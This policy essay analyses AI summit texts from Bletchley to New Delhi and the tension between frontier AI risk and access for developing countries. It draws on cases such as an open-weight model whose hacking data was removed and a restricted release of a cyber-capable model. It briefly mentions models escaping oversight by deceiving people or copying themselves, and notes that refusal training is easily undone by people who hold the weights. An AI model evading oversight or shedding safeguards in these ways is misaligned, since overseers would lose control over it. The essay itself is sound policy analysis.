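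Taking part can also give legitimacy to rules that others wrote. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament. Abungu and colleagues praise developing countries for making the treaty more balanced at its review conferences, but the five still have their weapons more than half a century later. An AI agreement might similarly stop newcomers from building or publishing powerful models while letting today's leaders continue, and signatures from Kenya and Indonesia would make it appear to have global support.

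This is a good reason to read a text carefully before signing it, but a weaker reason to stay away from the summit, because the rules will develop anyway. Orembo points out that safety institutes already test frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the companies, and that countries outside the institutes' network lose the chance to shape what the institutes test for. A minister can attend, argue for tests in Swahili, and still refuse to sign the text.

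Small states also have far more influence over how much damage an attack does to them than over whether anyone builds the model used in it. At the New Delhi session, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank described exercises in which large technology companies attack systems to find their weaknesses, and poorer countries learn to defend themselves. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, wanted countries and companies to report AI incidents in a common format, which could eventually lead to an international response centre.

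A small delegation could make a difference on these frontier-risk subjects. If Barbados learned within hours that hackers were using AI to exploit a flaw in common banking software, it could protect its banks whether or not any company had slowed its AI development. India could reasonably spend more of its time on how companies train and release their models, since those companies want its engineers, customers and land for data centres.

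## Do safety and access compete?

An early warning for Barbados's banks would also let their customers keep paying by phone, so safety and access don't conflict there. They do conflict when a company publishes the weights of a powerful model, because both a hospital in Malawi and a criminal gang can then run it. Sometimes a safety project and an access project are unrelated but need money from the same ministry.

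These situations differ in whether more money would end the conflict. With a bigger budget, a government could pay for both rural internet and research on loss of control, but it still couldn't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on access | Would more money end the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in local languages | Finds dangerous errors and weak safeguards | Shows which products work | Little conflict to end |
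| Incident response teams | Contain attacks | Keep digital services running | Little conflict to end |
| Public-health surveillance | Detects outbreaks early | Connects clinics and produces health data | Little conflict to end |
| Trained regulators | Block harmful products | Approve useful ones sooner | Little conflict to end |
| Publishing a powerful model's weights | Ends the developer's control over misuse | Lets anyone run and change the model | No |
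| Releasing a model only to chosen users | Gives defenders a head start | Shuts out everyone else | Partly, by paying to vet more users |
| Export controls on chips and models | Slow down rivals and some misuse | Make supply scarce or unreliable | No |
| Loss-of-control research and rural internet | The research may help | The internet connection helps | Yes |

### Measures that serve both aims

Local-language tests help health ministries choose products, and local knowledge can also improve frontier developers' tests. In *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel discussion at the American think tank Brookings, the policy researcher Jam Kraprayoon says that scam centres in places like Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. Kraprayoon wants safety tests to draw on what people in the region know about how the gangs behind them work. Without that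 knowledge, a laboratory in California could easily miss a kind of fraud that is familiar to police in Manila.

Incident response teams protect access that people already have. *Too Small to Save* (Ogden, 2026) notes that nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal financial account, and that lenders reached poorer customers mainly through digital systems because cash is expensive to handle. In December 2026, an attack on Ghana's financial system led the central bank to limit withdrawals. A trader in Kumasi who can't withdraw her savings may go back to cash, and a team that restores payments in a day instead of a month makes this less likely. Ghana had strengthened its response team with World Bank help before the attack, so having a team doesn't guarantee safety. Ogden calls the reaction to AI-assisted attacks in low- and middle-income countries practically zero. That overlooks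 efforts like Ghana's, but may be fair for the small rural lenders that worry him most.

Public-health surveillance collects reports from clinics and laboratories so that officials notice when an unusual number of people in one district have the same fever. They don't need to know at first whether the cause is natural or engineered. Surveillance is less closely linked to AI access, but a health service with connected clinics and digital records is also better able to use AI tools.

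Trained regulators can keep a bad product off the market, and can approve a good one faster because they know what to check. Costly tests could still drive suppliers out of a small market unless neighbouring countries accept each other's results.

### Does safety make people adopt AI?

Wiaterek and colleagues make a stronger claim, that safety and security are conditions for lasting innovation rather than obstacles to it. They argue that people take up a service when they expect it to work without harming them, and that investors prefer countries with clear and stable rules. Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of analogies.

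The best example is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service. Wiaterek and colleagues say its strong security and institutional backing reassured users. It was also a cheap and easy way to send money home, which probably mattered at least as much. Kenya's central bank checked how the service would protect customers' money, then let it start in 2007, four years before the country had a law on payment systems. So the case supports careful checks on a particular product more than it supports detailed regulation in advance.

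Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to consider local risks and limited engineering capacity. But the government mothballed the finished plant in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, partly because it stood near a volcano. I think the more natural lesson is that the site should have been properly studied before construction, which would have cost far less than the plant. A sceptic could say instead that safety worries kept a country from using a power station it had already paid for.

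The cybercrime figures are weak evidence that spending on AI safety raises adoption. Costa Rica's ransomware attack shows only that poor security can be expensive. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Africa's GDP was roughly $2.7 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion is about 0.15% of it, not 10%.

Public trust in AI is reportedly already high in Global Majority communities. If so, distrust can't be the main obstacle to adoption there, and price and connectivity are likelier ones. Trust might matter more after a scandal. A health ministry could test whether evidence of safety increases adoption by launching the same AI advice line in two sets of districts, publishing local safety tests in only one set, and comparing how many people use it in each a year later.

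### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

The Global South AI Safety Research Network is the best attempt so far to pursue both safety and access in one organisation. It launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the region are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent research groups could fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI after its release.

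Digital Watch records five projects for the first year:

- Build benchmarks for AI in several languages.
- Classify the harms AI does to women, so that researchers can record incidents consistently.
- Write guidelines for governments that buy AI.
- Develop better methods of evaluation, starting with AI's effects on jobs.
- Find out whether generative AI tools actually help doctors and other clinicians.

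The buying guidelines may prove the most useful, because a supplier has more reason to fix a model that fails in Tamil if a state government refuses to buy it.

Some harms that interest the network are hard to find in a laboratory. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. This is a hypothesis, but an evaluator who checks only whether the farming advice is correct would not think to test it.

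In May 2026 the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the Geneva summit. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), it will cover how AI is spreading, what harms it causes in particular places, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The report resembles the review of benefits and harms that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had wanted the New Delhi summit to commission.

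None of the five projects tests whether a model can write a cyberattack, help make a pathogen or escape human control. The network therefore combines access with protection from present harms, but does much less about frontier risk. This division of labour is sensible if the network's members can also influence the institutes that do test for those dangers.

### Open weights: the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

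In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights in November, after removing material on cyberattacks from the training data.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises at a later stage, when the model learns by attempting tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

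A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks and the released version in 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded in only 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Criminals could therefore already get a free model that was better at hacking than the released version.

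#### What did poorer users keep?

The coding model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A software firm in Nairobi can adapt Kimi and keep customers' data on its own machines.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of two models on security tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is open, cost $0.28 per task, and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Savings like that could decide whether a start-up in a poor country can afford to use AI, but they also help criminals.

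Few firms in Nairobi could run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, though. It builds on Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Nvidia's H200, a leading AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about ten just to hold a model of that size. Most users will rent the hardware or pay for an online service, which brings back some of the dependence that open weights should remove. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, who spoke on the Brookings panel, said that open models let African safety researchers inspect systems they could never build, but that the companies decide what to share and the researchers lack computing power, electricity and funding.

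#### What risk remained?

An 81% success rate in three attempts is still dangerous, because an attacker can try again or target a different flaw. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, at attacking three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network in the tests.

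Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws. These usually have a fix already, so they mainly threaten organisations that are slow to install it. Such organisations are probably more common in poor countries.

Moonshot defended the release by arguing that open weights shouldn't push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that closed models with stronger hacking skills had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. That is a good argument for a bank in Accra with a few competent engineers. The argument about closed models assumes that three months is long enough to prepare. For a rural lender with no security staff, how good the cheap hacking models are matters much more than whether the best one is open or closed.

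Removing data is still harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. AISI found that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily, because the model still has the ability. To add a skill the model never learned, they would have to collect the material and teach it. Safety and access do conflict in one respect, though. Removing more data might have made Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, but at some point it would probably have made the model a worse programmer, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same understanding as fixing one.

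### What would responsible openness look like?

The Oxford initiative wanted the New Delhi summit to adopt a framework for "responsible openness". Besides patent pools, the framework includes open licences with safeguards, copyright exceptions that make research and adaptation cheaper, and protection for traditional knowledge. It also suggests innovation sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely.

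These tools suit some dangers better than others. Before a lending program reaches the whole country, a sandbox could show that it rejects too many informal workers. A licence can stop a reputable company from copying a community's songs or medical knowledge. But a licence that forbids cyberattacks won't deter a criminal, while an honest firm has to pay a lawyer to find out what it may do. The restrictive licence on Kimi K3's weights, reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, burdens the people who obey it.

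Most of the models that developing countries need aren't close to the frontier. The initiative's example of a public AI resource is N-ATLAS, an open-source language model for several Nigerian languages. Publishing a model like that gives a criminal very little that better models don't already offer. Open weights conflict seriously with safety for a handful of the most capable models each year, but the conflict barely arises for a program that transcribes Hausa.

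### Restricted release: the case of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations rather than the public, through a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes as a head start for defenders. The organisations could find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals got a model as good.

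Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one large bank, JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

The trade publication ComplexDiscovery named 14 of those countries, and India was the only developing country among them. The list included no countries from Latin America, the Caribbean or Africa, so it left out Ghana, whose banks came under attack in December. The list is incomplete, so a bank in Brazil or Kenya might have had access. But there is no public evidence that one did, or that any developing country's government or central bank took part.

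Wealth didn't guarantee access either. The US Federal Reserve warned American banks about Mythos in April and then went without the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). But the Fed supervises some banks that did have it, while the Bank of Ghana supervised none that did.

Countries outside the programme still benefited from fixes to common software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that most of the newer partners provide infrastructure to many other countries. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, so users have to install fixes quickly.

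In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for "cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems". People without that access had to wait for others to provide fixes.

Anthropic could reduce this conflict while keeping release restricted. It requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, which is reasonable, since a careless partner could let criminals in. But the organisations that most need help are probably the least likely to meet those standards. Anthropic could give access to one well-protected regional team, which would check software for dozens of small banks. Kraprayoon suggested in 2025 that AI companies and Western governments share specialised tools, computing credits and distilled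 models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones). Each extra user adds some risk of a leak, but a few regional teams would add much less than a public release.

### Export controls

A government can override any such arrangement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled some access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June after an American export control directive. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported a worldwide withdrawal. Two weeks later, the American government let more than 100 "trusted" organisations, all in the United States, use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

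Controls like this may keep a dangerous model away from hostile governments, but they can also cut off a service to a hospital in Nairobi that isn't their target.

Controls on chips work more slowly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India and Kenya, could import. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the main limits applied. Kenya was unlikely to reach its limit soon, but India might have. Controls aimed at China can also affect poorer countries indirectly, because Chinese companies supply many of the best open-weight models. If a chip shortage delayed Moonshot's next free model, the delay would affect both criminals who would use it for hacking and the software firm in Nairobi that would use it for programming.

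### Which conflicts come from framing?

Many of the remaining conflicts between safety and access are over money and time, and often depend on who pays. Malawi loses nothing if Britain funds AISI to study loss of control, but if Malawi hires three people to do the same work, it can't spend their salaries on connecting clinics. Specialists are also scarce. At the network's launch in New Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, including ones in Africa and China and others through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate, since sitting on several committees leaves researchers little time for research.

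Other conflicts arise because people use "safety" to mean very different things. Wiaterek and colleagues say that the changing themes of AI summits have strengthened the idea that safety delays adoption. They also describe a 2025 summit in Kigali, outside the main series, whose Africa Declaration on AI emphasised development and paid less attention to systemic risks. A finance minister who believes that safety delays adoption might cut the incident response team for slowing innovation, even though the team keeps mobile payments running. Someone who has heard that open weights are dangerous might make the opposite mistake and object to publishing N-ATLAS.

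The Oxford initiative suggests that countries form coalitions around shared needs instead of dividing into North and South. Ghana and the Philippines, for example, could jointly ask Anthropic to give their response teams early access to its next hacking model, and ask Moonshot to remove more hacking material from its own model. Both measures would make the two countries' banks safer, and the first would also give the countries access to frontier AI.

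## What do the summit texts from Bletchley to New Delhi say, and who changed the agenda?

A declaration backed by dozens of governments would carry more weight than a joint letter from Ghana and the Philippines. Governments could use it to call for measures that both protect poorer countries from frontier AI and help them use it. The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to doing this. The Paris and New Delhi texts put access first but dropped frontier risk.

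### A test with four steps

A declaration that warns of engineered disease in one paragraph and praises rural internet in another hasn't reconciled anything. Governments often put unrelated subjects into one text because it is the cheapest way to get everyone to sign. To count as a reconciliation, a text should pass four steps:

1. It names both agendas, frontier risk and access for developing countries.
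2. It gives a reason why one matters to the other.
3. It adopts at least one measure that serves both.
4. Somebody carries the measure out.

Suppose ministers wrote that criminals could use a frontier model to shut down a small country's mobile payments, and that the ministers' governments would therefore pay for incident response teams in ten such countries. That sentence would pass the first three steps. It would pass the fourth once the teams were staffed and answering calls.

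The first step takes a few words, the third costs money, and the fourth can take years, so it is too early to say that the New Delhi measures have failed the fourth. The test also doesn't show whether a text is good, since a host might reasonably devote a summit to one subject and leave the other to somebody else.

The strength of a declaration also depends on its verbs. Governments that "resolve" or "commit" to do something give others grounds to complain if they don't. "Welcome" and "recognise" are weaker. "Take note of" is weaker still, because the UN General Assembly has formally decided that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

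### How often do the key words appear?

The table leaves out titles, headings and lists of signatories.

| Word or phrase | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" or "safety" | 15 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
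| "digital divide" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "developing countries" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) give the same totals for safety at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Their figure for Seoul is 14 because they used a shorter declaration that leaders signed the day before the ministers met.

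Counts like these can mislead. One of Seoul's 25 mentions of safety is in the phrase "social safety nets". The Paris and New Delhi texts are also much shorter than the first two, which explains some of the fall, but not a fall to zero. Governments can also discuss a danger without using any of these words, so it's necessary to read the passages themselves.

### Bletchley: one sentence on developing countries

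The declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) contains the strongest warning of the four summit texts. Governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to deal with them.

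The governments mention developing countries once, in the second half of a sentence about international collaboration. They "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help these countries build AI capacity, but they don't say whose policies they mean and offer none of their own. On frontier risk, by contrast, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation.

The signatories gave present harms more weight than access. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and transparency among the issues they called critically important, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them. They ranked frontier risks only slightly higher, calling the need to understand them "especially urgent".

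The Bletchley Declaration passes the first step, though barely on access. It comes close to passing the second in its closing paragraph, where governments promise more research on frontier AI safety so that everyone can enjoy the benefits of AI. This links safety to benefits in general, but it doesn't explain how the research would help a clinic in Kenya or what Kenya could contribute to the research.

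The closest thing to a joint measure is the promise to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. The International AI Safety Report, which also grew out of Bletchley, gives a few African governments some influence over the evidence through their advisers, but it doesn't provide computing power or language datasets.

### Seoul: detailed on both, but short of a reason

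Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit described the dangers much more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, though they didn't use the word "catastrophic". Paragraph 1.3 of their statement covers models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 covers models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting themselves without permission.

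The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless its developer added protections. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

On access, paragraph 3.2 recognises a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, to improve their abilities in "AI design, development and utilization". That goes further than Bletchley because it includes designing AI, not only using what others sell. Paragraph 3.3 encourages these countries to take part in joint discussions, but neither paragraph mentions money.

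Seoul falls short at the second step. In paragraph W4, the ministers call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" but never say how the goals are related. The leaders had used the same phrase the day before in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which no developing country signed. They came closer to giving a reason, saying that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI", so a wide range of people should join the conversation. This is a short version of the argument that frontier risk concerns everyone.

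On paper, the Seoul summit produced the best measure for both access and safety. In paragraph 1.6, ministers planned to share tests and good practice through their safety institutes or similar bodies, and recognised "the need for testing methodologies considering cultural and linguistic diversity". Such tests can serve both aims, but ministers did not promise to meet that need, and a country without an institute has little to share.

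Some of this work happened in 2025, when members of the international network of safety institutes, led by Singapore's institute, tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. The tests covered privacy, crime and attempts to get around safeguards, but not biological weapons or loss of control. Singapore has its own reasons to care about multilingual AI, so paragraph 1.6 may have had little influence on the exercise.

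### Paris: access moves to the front

The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists six priorities, and the first is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity. At Bletchley, governments had described frontier risk and present harms as urgent.

A three-sentence paragraph near the end covers safety. In it, governments praise the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The text doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals on thresholds in time for Paris.

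The Paris text does better than the Seoul text at explaining why access depends on safety. Its paragraph on safety begins by stating that harnessing the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". If the signatories had included frontier risk in what they meant by safety, this would have supplied the link missing from the Seoul text. Instead, it ties access to a much narrower idea of safety.

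The Paris summit's main new measure was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, to help with data, computing power, talent and the auditing of AI systems. This is mostly an access measure, though audits could also catch some faulty products. Participants also reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance. Both now exist, and the panel studies the dangers of frontier AI as well as languages and skills, so it arguably serves both the risk and access agendas. But UN members had already agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, so little of the credit for them belongs to the Paris summit.

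### New Delhi: the word "safety" disappears

After its preamble, the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) starts with access to AI. Governments call good digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites" for using AI, and want AI resources to be cheaper and easier to get. They refer to "all countries", whereas earlier texts singled out developing ones. Later sections cover subjects including economic growth, science, skills and energy.

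Only one section, "Secure and Trusted AI", covers protection. It says that understanding the "potential security aspects remains important", without naming any. The remedies governments recognise are security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation" while promoting the public interest. The text does not mention that any government has worried about AI and biological weapons.

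The New Delhi declaration dropped present harms as well as frontier risk, though the omission of present harms has attracted less comment. It doesn't mention bias, privacy, discrimination or human rights. The only drawback of AI that the governments acknowledge is its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The civil society groups at Bletchley had wanted present harms to come first.

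The New Delhi text therefore fails the first step. It resembles the Paris text on the second. The governments at New Delhi describe secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which gives poorer countries a reason to care about security but does not mention frontier AI.

The New Delhi text attracted more signatures than any earlier summit text. The Indian foreign ministry lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other accounts give slightly different totals. Twelve African countries signed, compared with seven in Paris and three at Bletchley. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the ministry's list.

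### What became of the joint measures?

Three initiatives from New Delhi could in principle serve both agendas, but all are voluntary. An Indian minister had told parliament on 3 December 2025 that the summit was meant to produce recommendations rather than "immediate binding regulations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). DFRLab objects in *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) that the declaration came without any way to hold governments to it.

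#### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the best candidate. The declaration describes it as a platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice "that all can access and adapt to their contexts". A health ministry could use the platform to check a medical chatbot before buying it, without inventing its own tests.

It seems to have started under a different name, "AI Safety Commons". CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists a panel on developing an AI Safety Commons for the Global South in its event agenda, *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. Singh and colleagues use the same name for a shared repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems there.

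Whether it serves both agendas depends on what goes into it. Tests for bias or for mistakes in Tamil would help with access and present harms. Software for measuring how well a model can attack computer networks would help with frontier risk. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away the program it uses to run such tests, and it co-hosted a session on open-source testing tools in New Delhi, so software of this kind could plausibly be included.

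Developers and governments keep some tests for biological weapons secret because the questions could help somebody build a weapon. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, and then a good score proves very little. A commons could teach more people how to test for dangerous abilities, but it would have to leave out the most sensitive tests.

There is little evidence that the Commons has been delivered. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework document for it. The OECD and its partners invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026, and the OECD's page on the session describes the Commons as "forthcoming". According to GPAI (2026), the ministers of the Global Partnership on AI also included contributions to the Commons in their list of work. None of these documents shows anyone using the Commons to test a model.

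The Indian government didn't publicize it much either. NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government press release from 27 March, covers the summit's main results without mentioning it. The release does mention the similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI success stories. Singh and colleagues suggest adding failures to that collection, including AI projects that harmed their users. A minister deciding what to buy would learn at least as much from the failures as from the successes.

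#### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

According to the declaration, the Charter is a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources, support local innovation and strengthen AI systems that can withstand shocks. That description contains nothing about frontier risk, so the Charter isn't currently a joint measure on access and risk. It could become one if its members agreed, for instance, to share security fixes along with models.

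The governments that signed the declaration only "take note of" the Charter, and far fewer endorsed the Charter itself. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, while Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article for an Indian magazine close to the ruling party, counts 22 countries. Some accounts make the Charter sound stronger than it is. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by an American consultancy, says it commits nations to expanding affordable access.

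It will also be hard to tell whether the Charter has worked. Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* points out that governments struggle to define diffusion. It could mean the number of people with AI tools, the number of local firms building on them, or the share of the economy they reach. A country where everyone has a free chatbot but no local company can afford to build anything might do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

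The accounts published up to the end of April list endorsements of the Charter, but no computing power, money or data that one country gave another under it. India announced a large expansion of its own computing capacity, with a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Companies, led by the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the summit. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the summit for a global AI fund of $3 billion, less than 2% of that amount. India's gains are therefore much easier to identify than Malawi's.

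Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) are harsher in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*. They argue that the declaration contains no concrete commitments to open-source AI, whereas recent trade agreements with the United States and the European Union force governments to adapt their laws to suit foreign digital services. They fear that small countries will spend money and energy on open datasets that mainly help large AI companies train their models. A dataset in a local language can also help a local clinic, so these countries still have reason to collect data, but also to decide beforehand what companies owe in return.

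#### The company commitments

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Their first commitment is to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, and their second is to test their models better across languages and cultures.

The second commitment comes close to what the Seoul ministers had wanted from governments. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward and describe what it would take to make it effective. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and a health benchmark translated from English may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India. The paper cites a better approach in Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective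 Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. These workers know which words patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

Such tests would serve access, but they would do little about frontier risk unless they also covered dangerous requests. The Indian ministry's wording, in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, refers to the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". A company could honour that without checking whether its model refuses a request in Hausa for help with a cyberattack. Adding refusal tests would be an inexpensive way to make the tests serve both access and frontier risk.

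The usage statistics are due by the next summit, but neither The Asia Group nor Kulkarni gives a deadline for the language tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima Process, so they would largely describe their own work. Bhatia and colleagues want independent testers and published results instead.

The Asia Group names eleven of the companies that signed, and none is Chinese, although Chinese developers supply many of the open-weight models that firms in poorer countries use. Accounts of the commitments from February to April described pledges and partnerships but no test results. Anthropic, for example, was working on local evaluations with three Indian organisations, including Digital Green, which advises farmers.

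The four texts compare as follows:

| Text | Names both agendas? | Gives a reason? | Adopts a joint measure? | Did anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Yes, with one sentence on access for developing countries | Only for benefits in general | Partly, a more inclusive research network | Partly, a scientific report with advisers from developing countries |
| Seoul ministers | Yes, both in detail | No, only "inter-related goals" | Partly, recognises the need for tests in more languages | Partly, joint tests in ten languages |
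| Paris | No, frontier risk is missing | Yes, but for a narrower idea of safety | Only by repeating plans for a UN panel and dialogue | Yes, through the UN |
| New Delhi | No, frontier risk is missing | Yes, but for security in general | Possibly, the Trusted AI Commons | Framework and call for tools by March 2026 |

### Who moved frontier risk off the agenda?

It is tempting to read a cause into the order of events. India hosted a summit and the word "safety" vanished, so perhaps the Global South removed it. Or Donald Trump returned to office, and three weeks later the Paris statement hardly mentioned safety. What governments said at the time fits neither story very well:

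- 22 May 2024: ministers in Seoul, including those of India, Kenya and Nigeria, plan proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit.
- 11 February 2025: the Paris statement appears without any. The United States and Britain don't sign it.
- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the American safety institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
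- 3 December 2025: India's government tells parliament that the New Delhi summit's themes include AI safety.
- 8 February 2026: a government note still lists "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of the summit's seven themes.
- 19 February 2026: the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

#### Developing countries

Developing countries wanted more on access, which helps to explain why access rose on the agenda but not why frontier risk fell. At Bletchley, Indonesia asked for a larger safety summit that also covered development, and other ministers made similar requests. I know of no statement from these years in which a developing country's minister asked a host to remove frontier risk from the agenda.

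The signatories of the Seoul statement wrote more about both developing countries and severe risks than those at Bletchley. Eight months before Paris, then, governments from both groups could agree on a text that covered both subjects. A declaration has no fixed length, so governments can include a paragraph on computing power without cutting one on biological weapons, and if either is missing, somebody decided to leave it out.

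#### France

France is the most likely source of the Paris text's priorities. It had planned the summit around its own five themes well before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. European delegations also had a draft statement three days before the summit opened, so the American vice president's speech in Paris can't have set the agenda.

French leaders also had an economic interest. France has an AI developer, Mistral, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the eve of the summit. A host trying to attract investors could plausibly prefer an optimistic agenda. But France also had reasons unrelated to money. Two summits had already dealt with safety, and the Paris participants listed jobs, energy and the public interest among the subjects they wanted to advance.

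#### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Singh and colleagues infer the American position from the vice president's speech, which called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation. Britain complained that the statement didn't say enough about global governance or national security.

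The United States refused to sign the Paris text, so it probably was not responsible for removing frontier risk from it. The refusal shows that the Americans disliked the text, which still mentioned safety, human rights and international governance. Britain's objection suggests that it thought the text had moved too far from security. Yet Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although it contained even less about security, so stronger language on security was evidently not a fixed condition for Britain's signature.

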